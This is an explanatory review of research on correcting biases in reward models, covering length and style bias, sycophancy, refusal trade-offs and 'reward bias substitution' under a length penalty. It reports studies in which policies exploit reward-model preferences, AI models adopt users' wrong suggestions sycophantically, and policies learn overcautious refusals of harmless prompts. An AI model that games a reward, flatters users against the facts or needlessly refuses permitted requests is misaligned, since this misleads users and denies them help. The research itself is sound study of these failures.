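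| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| One set of targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With one set of targets, accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14 points on the easy ones. Accuracy did not change in code. In chat, it rose from 30% to about 66% on the hard comparisons and fell from 91% to about 66% on the easy ones, so style no longer favoured either answer overall.

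Reweighting barely changed the model's accuracy when it compared answers in the same style, where style can't help or mislead. The reweighted model relied less on style but was no better at recognising the right answer.

The weights did more than correct for length. Their correlation with the length difference in a pair was only −0.23, and reweighting pairs by length alone overshot the target and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

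The estimates took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, although the weights can be reused within a model family. Applying them raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points for the one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Someone must supply a benchmark that exposes the bias, though nobody has to identify length or formatting as the problem. RM-Bench is designed to expose these two biases, and it was both the target and the main test here. RewardBench 2 wasn't an entirely independent check, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

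### Giving length its own score

ODIN, a 2024 method, changes the reward model itself by replacing the usual single output with two, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two outputs has to predict the label, while extra loss terms tie the length output to response length and keep the quality output uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output.

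The length output can capture whatever length explains about the labels. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so preventing the quality output from correlating with length may also remove some information about quality.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their own three-billion-parameter base model. On Chatbot Arena pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, ODIN chose correctly 46.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary reward model. On RewardBench it scored 49.6%, which is about chance. The policy trained on its scores wrote answers half as long as the starting policy's, and its win rate fell from 25.7% to 11.3%.

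These results are poor evidence of how well ODIN can perform, because they come from the developers of a competing method, who used a small base model that produced weak reward models under every approach. They do show that a large drop in length can accompany a large drop in quality.

### Subtracting the score expected at each length

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of two parts:

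score = underlying reward + bonus for length

To estimate the bonus for length, this method fits a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of scored responses. At each length, the fit gives most weight to responses of similar length and little weight to outliers. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at the response's length.

Suppose 100-word answers score 1.0 on average and 300-word answers score 2.2. A 100-word answer that scores 1.5 is 0.5 above average for its length, while a 300-word answer that scores 2.4 is only 0.2 above. The correction therefore ranks the shorter answer higher.

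The correction is right only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average, which is one of the method's stated assumptions. If 300-word answers really are better by 0.5 points, the correction subtracts those points as well, because the curve includes both bias and real differences in quality.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss 1.0. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character gave an average gain of 2.2. Models with a stronger length bias gained more.

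Huang and colleagues fitted each curve to the same responses they then tested, though without using the labels. Correcting 300,000 scores this way takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. The method works for any feature that a program can measure, such as Markdown formatting, but the developer has to specify the feature first.

The correction applies the same curve to every prompt, so it may not weaken the correlation between length and score among answers to a single prompt. *One Bias After Another* tested this on best-of-64 selection with five reward models. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

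On grade-school maths problems, the correction gave four of the five reward models a new preference for longer answers. For one of them, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This may be because hard problems lead to long solutions with low scores. The curve of score against length then slopes downwards, so subtracting it adds points for length on every problem, including those where the longer solution is no better.

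### Removing a direction from the activations

The main proposal in *One Bias After Another* is to edit the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers the model computes from a prompt and response just before the final score. The study tested this method on three Skywork models from 2025, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model from 2023.

The researchers first built a test in which length and correctness vary separately. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt a set of grade-school maths problems 100 times each, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is the original or the longer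 version.

To remove the bias, the researchers average the activations for the verbose solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that points from concise to verbose. For any new response with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

new h = h − (p · h) p

The final score is usually a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, so removing the direction p changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). If w · p is positive, the edit removes points the reward model was adding for verbosity; if it is negative, the edit restores points the model was subtracting. The developer must name the bias and supply examples of it, but doesn't need to know whether it raises or lowers the score.

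That mattered because the five models did not all have the same bias. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after the edit, along with accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after | RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% | 26.4%, 24.2% |
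| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% | 69.8%, 69.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% | 85.4%, 85.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% | 79.8%, 77.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% | 89.4%, 89.5% |

The OpenAssistant model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it preferred the correct solution 84% of the time when it was much longer. Each of the four newer models instead became 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose.

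The researchers call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The small language model that expanded the solutions may also have caused some of the drop by introducing mistakes or confusing repetition.

Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of the newer models. In Skywork Llama 8B, the two-point gain was not statistically significant. The OpenAssistant model lost its preference for length and then performed close to chance, because it had little ability to judge correctness even before the removal.

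On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest loss for any one model was about two points. The researchers conclude that the edit does not significantly harm accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the benchmark's first- and fifth-ranked models.

The direction came from maths problems alone, but it also affected other subjects. Across RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model and rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute model. The researchers see the rise as a partial reversal of overcorrection. But the Allen Institute model's scores already increased with length on that benchmark, so the stronger correlation may not be an improvement.

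Best-of-64 selection is closer to how developers use reward models. For general instructions, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts and tested it on 512 other prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the answers chosen after the edit had a length-controlled win rate of 51% to 54% against those chosen before it. For the Allen Institute model, the rate was 46%, significantly less than half.

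On maths problems, the average share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Reducing their length bias made almost no difference to which answers they picked, at least when the candidates were ordinary attempts by one small model, without deliberate padding.

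The edit also reduced a bias against answers that express doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 23 points. After the edit, the drop was at most two points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was unchanged. The edit had a side effect on maths questions that Skywork Qwen 8B could answer. The model had always scored a direct correct answer above the same answer with a hedge, but after the edit it scored the hedged answer higher about a quarter of the time.

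SteerRM, another method from 2026, also works inside the model without retraining it, by suppressing features that respond to Markdown. Its best result in the main tests, as *Patterning in Practice* quotes it, was a gain of 10.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and a loss of 5.5 points on the easy ones.

### Why sycophancy resisted the same treatment

*One Bias After Another* measured sycophancy using multiple-choice questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score. The user's message then suggested a wrong answer. Skywork Qwen 8B switched to the user's answer least often, on 24% of questions, and the OpenAssistant model most often, on 63%. The Allen Institute model switched on 58%.

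The researchers built a direction from responses that agreed or disagreed with a suggested answer and removed it as before. They also looked at questions that the reward model got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion from the user should help. The table shows simple averages over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Adopts a wrong suggestion, before and after | Adopts a right suggestion, before and after |
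|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 67%, 64% | 44%, 29% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 46%, 35% | 47%, 26% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 26%, 18% | 44%, 26% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 52%, 50% | 82%, 28% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29%, 24% | 39%, 26% |

Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The Allen Institute model lost 54 points of useful agreement and 2 points of harmful agreement. Some results also went in the opposite direction to the averages. On maths questions, the edit increased how often this model adopted wrong suggestions, from 76% to 89%.

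The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise each bias from the activations, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained to distinguish verbose from concise answers scored above 0.99 on all four newer models, but much lower after the researchers removed a single direction. Those trained to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one scored between 0.49 and 0.77. The activations seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether or not the user is right, so an edit that removes one kind of agreement also removes the other.

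A more precise direction might not be enough either. When a reward model can't answer a question, it has little basis for telling a right suggestion from a wrong one. The sensible policy would rely on the user's suggestion when the model is unsure and on the model's own judgement when it is confident, but removing a fixed direction reduces the suggestion's influence in both cases. With length, by contrast, the researchers wanted to treat every response the same way.

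### Remedies for compliance and refusal

Correcting a reward model's preference for long responses can make it favour refusals, because refusals are usually short. The reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* had this effect. With one set of targets, accuracy on RM-Bench's harmless requests fell from 96% to 52% when the correct, compliant response also had the more elaborate style. On harmful requests, where the wrong response was more elaborate, accuracy rose from 97% to nearly 100%.

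The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model not to refuse needlessly, but they also look like examples of length bias. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped.

Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining cut the loss on harmless requests from 44 points to 13, kept the gain on hard comparisons, and did not increase the loss on RewardBench 2. Setting separate targets by subject cut the loss on harmless requests to 2 points without special treatment of these pairs, but the loss on RewardBench 2 was 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

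Changing a few labels can also reduce errors in the other direction. Movva and colleagues weakened their reward model's preference for compliance by flipping 1,000 labels. They first had to find the bias against refusals, although their method of analysing the data is designed to reveal such biases without researchers specifying in advance which ones to look for.

Another approach is to train separate models for helpfulness and safety, as Dai and colleagues do in work from 2024 that Huang and colleagues mention. A single score hides how much helpfulness the model will trade for a given amount of risk. Suppose a burglary guide scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, while a refusal scores 0 for both. Adding the scores favours the guide by 1 point. With separate scores, a developer can reject any response whose safety score is below −1 and choose the most helpful of the rest.

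Two scores make the trade-off visible, but they don't prevent over-refusal, because the safety model can still react to alarming words in harmless requests.

Kim and Kumar's competing rewards act on the policy's training instead, and their effect depends on the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Suppose, as a simplification, that refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If 90% of the prompts are harmful, a policy that refuses everything averages 0.9, so learning to tell the prompts apart can add at most 0.1. The possible gain rises to 0.5 if half the prompts are harmful.

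Averaging a reward model's scores with those of a second judge on harmless prompts can reduce the effect of an error that only one of them makes, but it doesn't repair the reward model. If both score a needless refusal too highly, the policy can still learn to refuse.

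## Does removing one bias move the error elsewhere?

Weakening a reward model's preference for long answers can still make the policy worse if the policy then earns its reward in some other undesirable way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their training experiment, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter, but also less accurate and slightly more confident. The experiment doesn't establish that the policy replaced length with confidence as a way to earn reward. They also give a valid proof that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reveal such an outcome.

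### Training with a length penalty

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The reward model was Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five models in the tests of activation editing. The researchers subtracted a penalty from its scores:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 8, a response loses 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. The researchers trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four responses per prompt, β at 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens. They tried λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

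They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy also output a probability that its answer was right. The table shows averages over the four seeds. The fifth row gives the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

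| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

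Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the changes seen when it was applied. With λ at 8, the drop in open-ended accuracy and the rise in confidence were both statistically significant. With λ at 4, the changes were in the same direction but at or near the threshold for significance. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy.

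The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. A test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of only about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed widely.

### Why the policy might become more confident

Hedging makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to score it lower. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Suppose a ten-token hedge lowers the reward model's score by 0.5. A policy that drops the hedge then gains 0.5 points without a length penalty and 1.3 points with a length penalty of λ = 8.

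Features of a response are correlated, so changing the reward for one also moves the others. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Under the optimal policy, each feature's average then shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β.

In this example, length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. If the reward gives 1 point per unit of each and β is 1, optimisation raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the points for length, it raises average confidence by 1. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer offsets half of its effect.

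If the correlation were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1, so removing one bias can either strengthen or weaken another.

The experiment does not show that this mechanism was at work. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model gave extra points to the policy's more confident responses, though they expect such a test would confirm their reading. They also measured confidence as a stated probability on trivia questions, not as hedging in the responses that earned the reward.

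A length penalty may also harm accuracy directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that naively adding one often lowers the performance of reasoning models, even though their reward comes from checking answers against a known solution and so involves no learned preference for confidence. The damage seems avoidable. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), a bounded reward for brevity, applied only to correct answers on easier problems, shortened responses significantly with almost no loss of performance.

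### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a remedy by comparing the policy produced by the corrected reward with the one produced by the original. They check whether the true reward (the actual quality of the responses) rose or fell, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
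| **True reward rises** | Success | Success with a side effect |
| **True reward unchanged** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **True reward falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run with λ at 8 as harmful substitution because confidence changed and open-ended accuracy fell. Their definitions don't require the change in confidence to have caused the loss of accuracy. A policy that lost accuracy because it had too little room to answer, and also happened to become more confident, would get the same label.

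The label also depends on which measure is used as the true reward. The researchers used accuracy on trivia questions. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy, which didn't fall, the same run would count as neutral substitution. They did not rate the overall quality of the policy's responses to ordinary prompts, which is closer to what the reward model is meant to score.

Overcorrection can have two causes, which the researchers propose to tell apart by applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or half. If some partial correction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction has removed something useful, such as the extra information in longer answers.

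### Why a fixed set of responses can't distinguish them

Reward model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no calculation on such a set can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response.

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the benchmark the same and changes only the starting policy. It uses three features, labelled here length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of each, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the correction removes the points for length. The features are uncorrelated in the benchmark's responses, but length's correlations with confidence and accuracy differ between the starting policies. The table sets β at 1 and uses 0.25 for a value that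 the proof leaves open.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives identical results in all four cases because it does not depend on the starting policy. Adding more test pairs or features would not change this as long as the responses stay fixed.

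The third row is an odd example of substitution. Confidence falls along with length, so the policy relies less on both spurious features, and accuracy drops only because longer answers were somewhat more accurate. It still counts as substitution because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even an improvement. Changing the correlation between length and confidence to −0.5 would give a clearer example, since confidence would rise by 0.5 while accuracy would still fall by 0.25 and the benchmark results would stay the same.

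The theorem shows that a benchmark can't settle the outcome for every possible starting policy, but benchmarks can still be informative. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues summarise, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of PPO. A developer can therefore learn something about the resulting policy from a reward model's benchmark score, but not enough to certify a correction.

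There is an exception when the fixed responses come from the starting policy and β is known. A developer can then reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

Many benchmarks also can't detect changes in the spread of the scores, because they count only which response scores higher. A correction can change the spread without changing the order, and a wider spread has the same effect on the policy as a smaller β. In one of the paper's examples, removing the points for length makes the spread about 26% wider, because length had been partly cancelling the other features.

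The effect of removing a length bias can depend on which responses were used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that follows a curve as length increases, so its estimated slope depends on the lengths of the responses measured. With the same reward model and starting policy, removing a slope of 1.0 estimated on one set of responses lowered the true reward, while removing a slope of −1.4 estimated on shorter responses raised it. Real reward models may have a similar problem. The curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted rise steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flatten, so a penalty based on short answers would be too large for long ones.

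### Testing the optimised responses instead

By a second theorem, a developer can identify which of the six outcomes occurred from the responses of two policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by how those responses differ. The developer still needs a measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features.

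In practice, the list of features will be incomplete, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies. Developers should then report the spread of the scores, a quality measure independent of the reward model, and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Their own experiment used one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

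The Skywork model they used has other preferences that a policy could exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited it in 2026 by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 suspected features that a language model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover confidence.

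### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of remedies for biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that the remedy had removed a bias without shifting the policy towards another.

In five of the studies, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. One of the five added a length penalty to DPO, and at one value of β the policy's win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. The original study described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Another 12 studies reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to show whether the error had moved elsewhere. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the remedy's effect on policy quality.

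No study measured the policy's confidence, and only a few tracked any feature besides quality. One of these, CROME, trains reward models on extra pairs written with a language model's help. In best-of-N selection, its reward model selected refusals of harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the ordinary reward model did.

The survey mostly documents missing measurements, so it is not evidence that 30 remedies failed. The standard is also demanding. The researchers count only statistically significant changes, but they don't adjust for the number of features tested. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, a remedy with no side effects would have a 40% chance of appearing to shift at least one of ten independent features. The researchers chose this standard because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution.

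### Two length corrections on five reward models

The retests covered Huang and colleagues' curve-fitting correction and the activation edit from *One Bias After Another*, again with best-of-64 selection. The results match those in *One Bias After Another*, but that paper shares three authors with the newer one, so the two aren't independent evidence.

As the previous section described, the curve-fitting correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score across all prompts, but not among responses to the same prompt. The table shows the same-prompt result for each reward model on general instructions. The length-adjusted win rate compares the responses chosen after the correction with those chosen before it.

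| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All three Skywork models went from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones, the opposite of the correction's effect on maths problems.

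The selected responses became significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two, but every win rate was within two points of 50%. Skywork Qwen 0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short responses and the highest win rate, so the correlation within prompts also predicted the outcome poorly. The adjustment for length is imperfect. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on whether it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

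These tests don't show that one bias replaced another, because nobody measured whether the selected responses had become more confident or more sycophantic. Overcorrection could equally explain the two cases in which quality fell.

### Length and sycophancy in eight language models

Substitution requires features that are correlated in the responses policies write. To look for such a link, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to cases where other users had judged that they were.

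A language model judge labelled whether each response endorsed what the author had done. Endorsing responses were on average 124.5 characters (95% interval 109 to 140), or roughly 20 words, shorter than the others after the analysis accounted for differences between models and between prompts. This may be because disagreeing with someone takes more explanation.

The models also gave a one-word verdict on each post in a separate query. Responses from models that cleared the post's author were only 15 characters shorter than responses from models that did not, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The verdict and the judge's label agreed on 72% of responses, so the result depends on how sycophancy is measured.

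If the link is real, a length penalty could make a policy endorse users more often. The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured whether the policy gave up correct facts when a user objected, which is different from endorsing users. The starting model already gave in 65% of the time, and the researchers suggest that this left little room for an increase.

Reducing one bias may also reduce another. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for length also became more sycophantic, so a length penalty might reduce sycophancy in a policy like that one.

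### Evidence from other research groups

The closest independent result comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), as Lamparth and colleagues report it. Miao and colleagues applied the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues' study to policies based on Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek models, with a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which a length penalty could well encourage. But Miao and colleagues showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare the refusal rate with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

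Better-controlled evidence comes from image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studied images with two misleading cues. Methods that reduced a classifier's reliance on one cue made it rely more on the other. Those classifiers learned from fixed, labelled images, whereas a policy under reinforcement learning changes the responses that the reward model scores.
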